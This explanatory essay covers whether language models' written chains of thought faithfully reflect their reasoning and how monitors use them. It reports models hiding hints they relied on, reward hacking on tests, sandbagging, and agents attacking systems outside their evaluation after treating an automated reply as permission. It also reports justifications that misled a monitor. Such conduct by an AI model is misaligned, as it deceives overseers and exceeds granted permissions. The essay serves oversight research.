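MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten games and $1 million for a further hundred. It estimated that a hundred games would total about 30 million words and take 20 years of authors' work. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for safety plans that depend on readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence about whether modern systems could produce them. He also thought GPT-3 might be unable to use the data at all.

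Harlan (2024) announced in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* that the project was closing, and described the idea as having seemed relatively promising but still a longshot. Reasoning models arrived later that year without any such collection of handwritten thoughts. MIRI was right that models could produce useful intermediate text, but it seems to have overestimated how much such text people would need to write specially.

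Tamera Lanham proposed something closer to today's monitoring in *Externalized reasoning oversight*, posted in August 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting was already improving results, so she suggested making models reason in text and inspecting that text for deception or attempts to gain power. Researchers would need a way to test whether the reasoning was authentic, models that passed the test, and tools for overseeing what the models wrote. If all that succeeded, she expected stronger assurance than checking outputs alone would give.

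One of her ideas for making models depend on their text was to build them with fewer layers, so that they could do less in a single pass. This follows from the working-memory argument, but she recognised that such models would also have to remain competitive. She warned that training models to write reasoning people approve of could teach them to disguise their actual reasoning. She also accepted that her plan would not address every danger. For example, a system might cause great harm as a side effect of a large project without reasoning about the people it hurt, and an overseer would find no bad intention in the text.

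In a later interview, Lanham said she had become more worried that developers would find another way to give models extra computation without producing readable reasoning. She still thought it worthwhile for a few people to bet that the existing approach would continue. At first, her own work mainly tested whether written reasoning was authentic, and by July 2023 she was posting about how to measure its faithfulness.

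## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the text could influence the answer, but it doesn't have to. Someone who has already chosen a flat can still list the pros and cons of three flats before announcing the choice. A model could likewise write out its reasoning after its hidden state had already determined the answer.

Since 2023, researchers have mostly used two methods to check whether the written reasoning produces the answer. In one, they change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, which tests whether the trace is operative. In the other, they add something to the question that sways the answer and see whether the addition appears in the reasoning, which tests whether the trace is complete.

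### Changing the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with 175 billion weights on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four TVs. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%.

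The researchers then replaced the 24% in the model's reasoning with 20% and let it continue from there. It calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still gave the figure as 24%, so the model was relying on its own text even where the text contradicted the question.

In another test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest science set right without written reasoning, so it rarely needed the reasoning it wrote there.

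This mostly fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between needing to write and tending to write. But answers can depend on reasoning that barely improves them. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only set where the answers depended more on the text.

Larger models relied on the text less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, reliance on the text also fell as the models grew and as the sums got easier. One model may therefore depend on written reasoning for a task that its successor can do without it, though the successor may still depend on writing for harder tasks.

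If researchers rewrite or remove a step in the written reasoning and the model's answer changes, the text had some effect. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that language models often have several internal routes to the same result, so another route may take over when researchers remove a step. Rewritten steps may also look so unlike the model's usual text that the model behaves unreliably.

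Barez and colleagues also describe cases where a model writes down an error but doesn't use it in later steps. Suppose a model is finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12. It writes that the third side is 16, but later uses the correct length, 13, and gets 30. Following the written steps would give 33, so the model must have found the 13 in some way that the text doesn't show.

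### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested completeness by giving models example questions whose correct option was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that option for a new question. When that option was wrong, they still argued for it in detail and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

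These were ordinary models prompted to reason. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in about 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

The rates also vary between experiments on the same model. Barez and colleagues cite work by Chua and Evans in which R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. Training a model to reason at length seems to make its traces more complete. But the gap between R1's 39% and 59% suggests that no single rate can measure how complete a model's traces are, because the rate depends on the hints and probably on how researchers score the replies.

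MYCIN's execution record could not have omitted a hint in this way, because it listed every rule the program tried. A language model's trace is not guaranteed to be complete, so a doctor might read a careful argument for a diagnosis without learning that the model took it from another doctor's guess in the referral letter.

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They require the steps to be sound, to influence the answer, and to disclose all the relevant causes. They attribute much of the problem to the transformer, which processes many things in parallel, while a written argument has to present one line of reasoning. They also estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way of interpreting the model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, such as self-driving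 cars.

They don't want developers to abandon written reasoning, which they consider useful for communication. They advise checking it by other means before relying on it, for example by altering the network's hidden states and seeing whether the effect on the answer matches what the text implies.

### The objection to hint tests

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests fail to distinguish leaving something out from misrepresenting the reasoning. Any short text about a large parallel computation has to omit most of it, so a trace might describe part of the computation accurately without mentioning the hint.

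They first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint. One hint was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, another put the answer in the question's metadata, and the third marked it with black squares. When a model switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint.

Then they applied other measures to the traces that had failed. For one measure, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, they counted the chain as faithful, since it had contributed to the answer. In many settings, more than 20% of the failed traces passed, and in one setting as many as 60% did.

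In another test, researchers retrain the model to unlearn a single reasoning step, then ask the question again without letting the model write out any reasoning. If the answer changes, the step presumably expressed something the model had been using internally. For one of the three models, at least half of the traces the researchers could test contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

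Their most direct evidence comes from separating two ways a hint can affect the answer. It can act on the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Zaman and Srivastava had the model write one chain of thought for the plain question and another for the question with the hint, and then mixed the questions and chains. If P(question, reasoning) is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, the two effects are:

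```
direct   = P(hinted question, plain reasoning)  − P(plain question, plain reasoning)
indirect = P(plain question, hinted reasoning)  − P(plain question, plain reasoning)
```

To measure the indirect effect, the hint is removed and the model answers using only reasoning that it wrote under the hint's influence and that never mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this reasoning made the hinted answer more likely for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The effect was often about as large as the direct one. These chains of thought therefore carried part of the hint's influence, rather than only justifying a decision the model had already made.

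Results on larger models were more mixed. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the text it wrote under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely, so the text did not carry the hint's influence in that setting.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model would mention the hint if given more attempts. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of a given number would mention it. With the professor hint and 16 attempts, that probability was almost 90% for one small model and below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference to the small models with the metadata and black-square hints. The researchers suggest that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging.

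The program the researchers used to decide whether a trace mentioned the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the traces that did. When the researchers repeated the first two measures on traces that contained none of the hint's words, their findings didn't change.

The objection refutes the claim that these traces have nothing to do with the answer. It doesn't show that the traces are complete, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that it does. Suppose a model gives three biological reasons for choosing B but would not have chosen B without the professor's opinion. The three reasons may have helped produce the answer, which would make the trace at least partly operative. But a reader would conclude that the biology led the model to B, when the professor's opinion led it to look for biology that supported B.

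Sampling more traces could help an overseer who has the resources to do it. But it helped least with the metadata hint, which resembles an answer key left in a file. Overseers would particularly want to know if a model had used such a key.

### Which steps matter?

A long chain of thought can have hundreds of steps, so a person checking one would like to know which steps to examine. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text reveals this. In one example, a model working on a competition geometry problem writes that it may have set up the problem incorrectly and will check. Later, it writes that it may have put point A in the wrong place. The two steps look equally important, but only the second affected the outcome.

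To measure a step's importance, the researchers stopped the model just before the step, let it finish the problem 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then repeated this from just after the step. The difference between the two rates is the step's *advantage*. The general check on the setup had an advantage of zero. The check on point A exposed a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

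Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were confident that it changed this probability by more than ten percentage points. When one small model worked on mathematics problems without its long reasoning mode, only about 2% of its steps were consequential. They then asked other language models to find those steps by reading the text. The best of these models did better than chance, but its score was about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements.

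Training a model specifically to find consequential steps helped, though much more with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers looked at the 0.5% of steps that each trained model ranked as most important. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, 55–60% of those steps were consequential for the better models, close to the highest rate that noise allowed. In correct solutions, only 8–16% were, when about 72% was possible. This may be partly because the decisive step in a wrong solution is often the last one, which is easy to spot because it gives an answer that the earlier reasoning hadn't been leading to.

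The judges were language models assessing small Qwen models, mostly on mathematics, and human experts might do better. Still, the results suggest that an auditor with time to check only five of five hundred steps could easily choose the wrong five, even if she understood every sentence.

These results don't show that the other 98% of steps were useless. Advantage measures whether a step was a turning point, not whether the answer needed it. When a model adds 29 and 57 on a scratchpad, it has to write down the carried 1. If it would write that 1 correctly in all 50 attempts, the step has no advantage, yet a model that left it out might get the sum wrong. Du and colleagues make the same point with a logic problem.

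They are less careful about another result. When they turned on a model's long reasoning mode, the share of solutions that were likely to succeed from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began to respond. But the model wrote out its reasoning in each of those 50 attempts, so a high chance of success at the start might only mean that it could reliably work out the answer in writing.

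Du and colleagues also measured how a hint affects the steps. They gave a small reasoning model 100 accounts of everyday moral conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its chains of thought had at least one consequential step. With a hint that the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. The hint had usually made the verdict predictable before the model wrote its first step.

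This is compatible with Zaman and Srivastava's finding that hints can act through the text. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the hint was still in the question during all 50 attempts. The hint had already made the answer nearly certain, so a step that passed on the hint's influence would not have raised the answer's probability.

### Letting a program do the reasoning

Developers can have another program carry out a model's written steps instead of testing whether the model used them. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a language model write its reasoning as a Python program, which they then ran in an ordinary Python interpreter. The interpreter's output was the answer, so the model could not give an answer that its written steps did not produce.

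This made the model, OpenAI's Codex, much better with large numbers. On a set of school mathematics problems, it got 66% right with a normal chain of thought and 72% with programs. When the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a much larger one, its accuracy fell to 23% with a chain of thought but only to 61% with programs. When the model had to predict the output of its programs instead of having an interpreter run them, it got only 23% of the original problems right.

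One of the problems concerns a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many loaves does it have left? In a normal chain of thought, a model subtracted the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them and answered 62. The correct answer is 74. Here is the same mistake as a program, written for illustration:

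```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold - returned
```

The interpreter also gives 62. Anyone can rerun the program to confirm that 93 + 39 is 132 and that the last line gives 62, or change a number and see exactly how it affects the result. This trace is as operative as MYCIN's, and it leaves out nothing that the interpreter did.

But the mistake is in the minus sign before `returned`, and the interpreter can't detect it because its input is only the program, not the story about the bakery. The choice to subtract returned loaves came from the model's hidden state as it processed the story. A person who understands both the story and the program can catch the error by comparing them. Automating that comparison would require first translating the story into a form a program could process, and that translation could contain the same mistake.

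*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) separates these two stages. A language model translates the question into a mixture of ordinary language and code, and a conventional program then works out the answer. According to the project's website, DebugML, the code can be Python, a logic language called Datalog, or a language for describing planning problems. Lyu and colleagues say that their method guarantees a faithful explanation of the answer, which is true of the second stage. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system for logic puzzles, says more carefully that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly.

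A model could decide on an answer first and then write a program that produces it. Lanham and colleagues recognise that executing the program to get the answer means the program can't be an explanation made up afterwards, but they warn that methods like this may still have some of the problems they found in ordinary chains of thought.

As in MYCIN, the names in such a program don't affect the result, but here they help the language model write the code. When Gao and colleagues removed the comments from their example programs and replaced the variable names with random characters, the model did worse on two sets of problems than it did with an ordinary chain of thought. The finished program doesn't show how much the readable words helped.

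### Checking proofs

Mathematicians can check written reasoning more strictly with Lean, a programming language in which they state a theorem and write out its full proof. A small program then checks that every step follows. Unlike MYCIN's trace, a proof that a language model writes and Lean accepts gives readers an excellent reason to believe its conclusion, even if they know nothing about the model. However, the proof needn't resemble the way the model found it.

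Lean checks the theorem someone wrote in Lean, which may differ from the one they had in mind. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, so a curve over a closed interval, for instance, has a highest point. A correct Lean version has to say that the set isn't empty, which most people would take for granted, because the statement is false without that condition.

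Swapping "every" and "some" causes a subtler error. According to the theorem, some point is at least as high as every other. A careless translation could turn this into "for every point, some point is at least as high", which is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a one-line proof of that version, and a later reader might cite it as the real theorem.

Even a simple symbol with a constant meaning can mean something a reader wouldn't expect. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, lists several symbols that have caused mistranslations. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 equals 0.

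Language models often make these mistakes when they translate. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested a system on 227 mathematical statements. Lean accepted 198 of its translations as well-formed, but only 131 met the researchers' standard for correct meaning. The system used Lean's error messages to repair its translations, which sometimes produced a valid statement of a different theorem. In one case, it left out the condition that the matrices in a group must have inverses, so the statement also covered a set containing only the zero matrix, which is not a group of the intended kind.

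*LeanSide* (2026) found a similar problem in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that the system had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match, and Lean rejected the step as written. The system revised its translation until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's error despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

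A system that checked a language model's reasoning in this way might have the same weakness. Its translation would be least reliable for the steps that contain mistakes, which are the steps the check is meant to find.

Developers can add safeguards against bad translations, but *Beyond Correctness* (2026) shows how hard it is to anticipate every failure. Its developers first required that Lean accept the file, and got an empty file. They then required a definition, and got one that simply declared the property true. After they tightened the check again, they got a correct definition but no theorem. Two more rounds produced a definition with a gap and a theorem missing half its statement.

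Another approach is to translate the same text twice and compare the results. *SymDiag* (2026) does this for each step in a chain of thought and flags the step if the two versions disagree. *HyperLogic* (2026), a collection of logic problems in Chinese, used independent translations by two models as well as audits and human experts, and still warns that its answers may not reflect the original text. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that a translation is right, because two models could both wrongly read "returned" as a reason to subtract.

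For a theorem, a person may only need to check the statement carefully and let Lean check the proof, since the statement is usually much shorter. Many decisions can't be split this way. A model that assesses loans could write a program that adds up points for income and debt and refuses anyone who scores below 60. The program would run exactly as written, and an auditor could check every refusal. But she could not learn from running it why the model chose 60, or whether it did so because of the people that cutoff would exclude.

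## What does reading the reasoning reveal in practice?

The auditor who wants to know why a model chose a cutoff of 60 needs a fairly full account of its reasons. Many people who oversee AI systems ask narrower questions, such as whether a model cheated on a task, and they can often answer these from an incomplete trace.

Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program until it passes a set of tests, and the model writes three hundred lines of reasoning. In one line, it notes that every test expects the number 7, so the program could just return 7. The trace may leave out much else, such as how the model found the right file and why it gave up on a proper repair. An overseer who reads that one line still knows enough to reject the work. A trace that included everything except that line would be more complete but much less useful to her.

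In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is not fully faithful, because it omits a step the model used, but any reader who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. The researchers therefore care about faithfulness only where it affects *monitorability*, the degree to which an observer can detect a property of a model's behaviour from the available evidence. Monitoring can fail because the text leaves out the relevant fact, or because the fact is there and the observer doesn't understand it.

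*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) similarly requires only that a monitor can tell whether something was a key factor in an answer, because no chain of thought could or should reflect every detail of the computation.

The reader of a reasoning trace is often another language model. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, one leading model typically monitors another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them.

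### Scoring a monitor

A monitor can miss cheating, or it can accuse an honest model. Guan and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a score called g-mean²:

```
g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate
```

Suppose a monitor reads the records of 100 runs in which a model cheated and 100 in which it didn't. It flags 90 of the cheating runs and passes 80 of the honest ones, so it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does one that flags nothing. A monitor that flags runs at random has an expected score of 0.25 at best, when it flags half of them.

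The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, which makes different tests easier to compare, but a monitor with a good score can still raise many false alarms if cheating is rare. If a model cheats in 10 of 10,000 runs, the monitor that scored 0.72 would catch 9 of them and also flag 1,998 honest runs. People checking its warnings would find about one real case in every 220.

The score also depends on which model reads the reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, larger and more capable models were generally better at monitoring the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the model under observation, but it still needs a particular monitor to calculate g-mean². A change in the score from one year to the next could therefore come from either the monitor or the model it observes.

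### Finding out what the model did

To count a monitor's misses, researchers need to know independently what the monitored model did. Guan and colleagues introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI summarises in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The evaluations provide this knowledge in three ways.

*Intervention* evaluations, which build on the hint experiments in the previous section, change something in the task and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the model's behaviour. The model might have given the hinted answer anyway, so the researchers run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If the model chooses the hinted answer, B, in 80% of the runs with the hint and 20% of the runs without it, the total effect of the hint is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Dividing that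 by 0.8 gives 0.75, which suggests that the hint accounts for about three quarters of the B answers in the hinted runs. Nobody can tell which ones, but a monitor that attributed every B answer in those runs to the hint would probably be wrong about a quarter of the time.

*Process* evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Human experts list these ways, and the monitor has to work out which one the model used.

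In *outcome-property* evaluations, researchers study behaviour they can measure reliably from the result. In some programming tasks, for example, they can tell whether a model exploited the scoring procedure instead of solving the problem. They then test whether a monitor can find evidence of this in the model's reasoning or actions.

Some of the evaluations involve no misbehaviour. Others concern bias, lying, cheating, or *sycophancy*, which is changing an answer to please the user.

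### What the reasoning adds

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that had only the model's actions and final output. This makes sense for the intervention tests, because an answer of B looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied it from a hint. OpenAI also varied how long the monitor could reason. Extra reasoning helped more when the monitor could read the other model's chain of thought, perhaps because a list of actions often doesn't contain the information the monitor needs.

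OpenAI describes most leading reasoning models of the time as fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Scruples, an evaluation of sycophancy, was a clear exception, with very low scores. Du and colleagues found that a hint can make a verdict predictable before the model writes its first step. This may explain the low scores, because a model that already leans towards the user's view doesn't need to write anything about it.

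Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times the pretraining computation of the smallest, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that wrote a lot could do nearly as well as a large model that wrote little, and it was easier to monitor. A developer who chooses the smaller model pays for more computation and accepts slightly worse results, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. The finding fits the working-memory argument, since a larger network can do more within each forward pass and needs to write down less. But the size of the tax is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well.

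The length of a chain of thought may matter less for monitoring when comparing models with different designs. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares Google's Gemma with a variant that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. The variant wrote shorter chains of thought in every evaluation but was about as easy to monitor.

An overseer can also question a model afterwards. The researchers asked models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" with the original reasoning still in context. This helped monitors, especially when the model had first reasoned only briefly, and repeating the question helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the new chain of thought that preceded it, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. OpenAI tried only a few questions and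 calls these results preliminary.

Across two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. This is reassuring about 2025 training methods, but two runs are a small sample. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

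*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports that monitoring can fail even when a model needs written reasoning to complete a task. A model that needs to write out a long calculation might still omit the hint that led it to choose that calculation.

### When there is nothing to find

A low evaluation score can be good news. OpenAI has an evaluation for *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing worse than one can. Late in a large reinforcement learning run, a model's score on this evaluation appeared to fall, as if the model had learned to hide its sandbagging.

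Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. It still got some problems wrong, and by chance it sometimes made more mistakes in the 30 runs with the intervention than in the 30 without it. The scoring method counted any such difference as a real effect, so the monitor lost points for failing to find signs of sandbagging in what were often ordinary mistakes.

The researchers now randomly split each problem's 30 runs. They use 18 to decide whether the problem qualifies, meaning that the intervention had an effect unlikely to be due to chance, and calculate the score from the other 12. If they used the same runs for both, they would overestimate the effects, because some problems show large effects partly by chance. Fewer than a tenth of the sandbagging problems qualified after about 600 training steps, so the researchers no longer consider the later scores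 reliable enough to report.

Outside OpenAI, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same split, along with g-mean², to compare a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash, which is similar in size and exposes its full chain of thought. The two models scored about the same on the process tasks.

However, better statistics can't make up for missing examples of misbehaviour. In the DiffusionGemma study, the model never misbehaved in the one public outcome-property test, so a monitor had nothing to detect. As models behave better under test, researchers may have to rely on evaluations of harmless behaviour, and OpenAI says nobody yet knows how well those predict failures in real use. Models may also distinguish tests from real use, so a monitor could score well on artificial cases and still miss rare real ones.

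### Reasoning as evidence after an incident

In July 2026, the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed a breach by autonomous agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations.

Investigators of such a breach would want to know whether the agents realised they had left the test, which they often can't tell from a list of actions. An agent that knew it was attacking an outside company might run the same commands as one that thought the company's systems were part of the exercise. The difference matters to a developer deciding what to fix, because clearer instructions could stop a confused agent but might not stop one that knew. Written reasoning can help distinguish the two, although an agent might not write down everything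 it realised.

Help Net Security also describes a simulation in which the reasoning added evidence of this kind. AISI was testing whether GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, would attack systems outside the scope of its task. The model often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval.

An overseer who saw only the actions might conclude that the model had misunderstood an ambiguous reply. In some cases, though, the model wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, which was a good reason to doubt that anyone had approved the attack, and it went ahead anyway. An overseer who read this would learn that clearer wording might not prevent a repeat. AISI cautions that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that the environment was simulated.

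### When the reasoning made a monitor worse

AISI also tested how well a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, could monitor GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that the monitor missed 19% of the records containing a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought.

One possible explanation is that the monitor accepted the agent's explanation as true. Suppose an agent has permission to test five computers and connects to a sixth. The violation is obvious from a list of actions alone. But if the agent adds that the sixth computer belongs to the same project, and that it asked about the scope and was told to use its judgement, a monitor might allow the connection even though nobody had given permission.

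MYCIN's explanations carried little risk of this kind, because they only listed rules and facts. Language models learned to write from people, who often write to justify what they have done. A model might mislead the monitor without intending to, because its own reasoning had already led it to accept the justification. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research into a related danger, that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

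Nobody has shown that this happened in AISI's test. According to Exame, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the newer model, doesn't explain why the monitor got worse or how many records the comparison included. The monitor may instead have paid less attention to the actions because they came with so much other text. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra might be unusually likely to accept GPT-6 Astra's justifications. A monitor from another company would help test this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI says the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

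The figures also leave out false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flagged 40% of the harmless records when it saw only actions, and 1% when it could read the reasoning as well. These numbers are invented, but they would give nearly identical scores:

```
actions only            0.81 × 0.60 = 0.49
actions and reasoning   0.49 × 0.99 = 0.49
```

In that case, the reasoning would have made the monitor flag fewer actions overall, without making it worse by this measure at distinguishing violations from harmless actions. The developer could correct for this by instructing it to flag more. If false alarms stayed the same or rose, the reasoning did make the monitor worse. Either way, a monitor that misses half of the violations is a poor safeguard.

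The result therefore doesn't overturn OpenAI's finding that reasoning usually helps. Many of OpenAI's evaluations test for something that the actions barely show, such as whether a hint influenced an answer. In AISI's simulation, the actions alone exposed about four in five violations, so there was less left for the reasoning to reveal and more chance that it would make a violation seem excusable. The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that monitors with access to both actions and reasoning could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape by GPT-6.2 Astra.

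A developer could guard against persuasive reasoning by running the monitor twice, once on the actions alone and once on everything, and investigating if either run raises an alarm. On AISI's records, this would have missed at most the 19% that the monitor missed when it read only the actions. It would also produce more false alarms, because even a true explanation could no longer clear the agent of suspicion. When an agent claims it had permission, the monitor should look for the message that granted that permission.

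## Do the words keep their meaning as models are trained harder?

When an agent writes that the owner gave permission, a monitor can check this claim by looking for the owner's message, but only if "owner" and "permission" have their ordinary meanings. This is the fourth test, constancy of meaning, and a model could come to fail it without anyone intending that.

The risk comes from how reinforcement learning scores a reasoning model. In the simplest version, the model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Its expected reward on a question is

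```
the sum, over every chain it might write, of
P(chain | question) × P(correct answer | question, chain)
```

Here the chain affects the reward only through the answer it leads to. Suppose a model solves a problem equally often whether it writes "the remainder is 3" or "leftgate 3". Both chains earn the same reward, so training does not push the model toward the one a person can read. If "leftgate 3" leads to the correct answer slightly more often, training will make it more common.

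Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove a general version of this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They define language drift as the KL divergence between what people would write in response to a prompt and what the model writes. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. When training rewards only correct answers, drift can grow without limit while the reward never falls. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a fixed set of examples, does limit drift, because a model that drifts too far stops imitating the examples well.

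That proof is about what can happen in training. In practice, the language habits a model learns in pretraining limit drift, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. They expect drift mainly when the task is new to the model and it has to discover a new method.

Odd vocabulary can build up as a by-product of training. Developers may also distort the wording by penalising long chains, which favours compressed text, or by grading the reasoning itself, which favours text that conceals the model's actual reasoning. They can remove these last two pressures by changing the reward.

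### Drift into odd vocabulary

Many users have already seen mild drift. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", and a programmer could work out that this means only owners can merge. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, but bilingual people do this too, and a reader who knows both languages misses little.

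A much worse fragment of reasoning came to light when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5. The phrases "Ear illusions" and "But forging above" appear in it just before an ordinary remark about the final steps of some code. A monitor can tell that it doesn't understand "ear illusions", but nothing alerts it when an ordinary word has changed its meaning. In another of Sullivan and Koller's examples, a small model working on a problem about dog grooming confuses the cost of the dog with the cost of the grooming. McDermott complained about programmers who gave their symbols misleading names, but no programmer chose the words here.

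To see when drift occurs, Sullivan and Koller trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school mathematics problems, running each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with imitation of written solutions. They then cut the models' chains of thought off at various points, showed them to three other language models without the question, and asked what answer each chain was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the readers did worse with chains from reinforcement learning than with chains from imitation, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen, the training method made almost no difference.

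Qwen could already solve many of the problems before this training. It often lost marks because it kept going after its answer and made up more questions, so a large part of what it had to learn was when to stop. Llama and Gemma had solved fewer than one problem in ten and had to learn how to solve them. This fits the hypothesis that new tasks cause drift, but supports it only weakly, since Qwen is a single exception and differs from the other two models in other ways. All three models are also tiny by current standards, and none drifted nearly as far as GPT-5 did in that fragment.

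The researchers also had the trained models read each other's chains. Llama models trained with reinforcement learning were worse at this than Llama models trained by imitation, and the same was true of Gemma. The five runs of each model started from the same network and used the same problems, so they seem to have diverged during training. If larger models behave this way, a developer could not assume that a monitor trained to read one model's reasoning would understand the next model's, or even that another run of the same model could read its reasoning.

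Sullivan and Koller draw a bleaker conclusion from another of their proofs, which shows that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. On their reading, developers may have to accept less and less readable models in order to get more capable ones. But their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, and this makes the result weaker than it sounds. Suppose people get a certain sum right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning that people would write:

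```
model is right 99.9% of the time
drift = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001)           = 0.37

model is right 99.9999% of the time
drift = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999999) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.000001)     = 1.06
```

The drift has nearly tripled, and no word of the reasoning has changed. The model has just become more reliable than people are.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people can't solve, human-like reasoning would be wrong, so a model that wrote it and still answered correctly must be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English that people hadn't thought of, as a mathematician does when she publishes a new proof. The measure counts that as drift too. So the theorem doesn't establish that models must use strange wording to become more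 capable.

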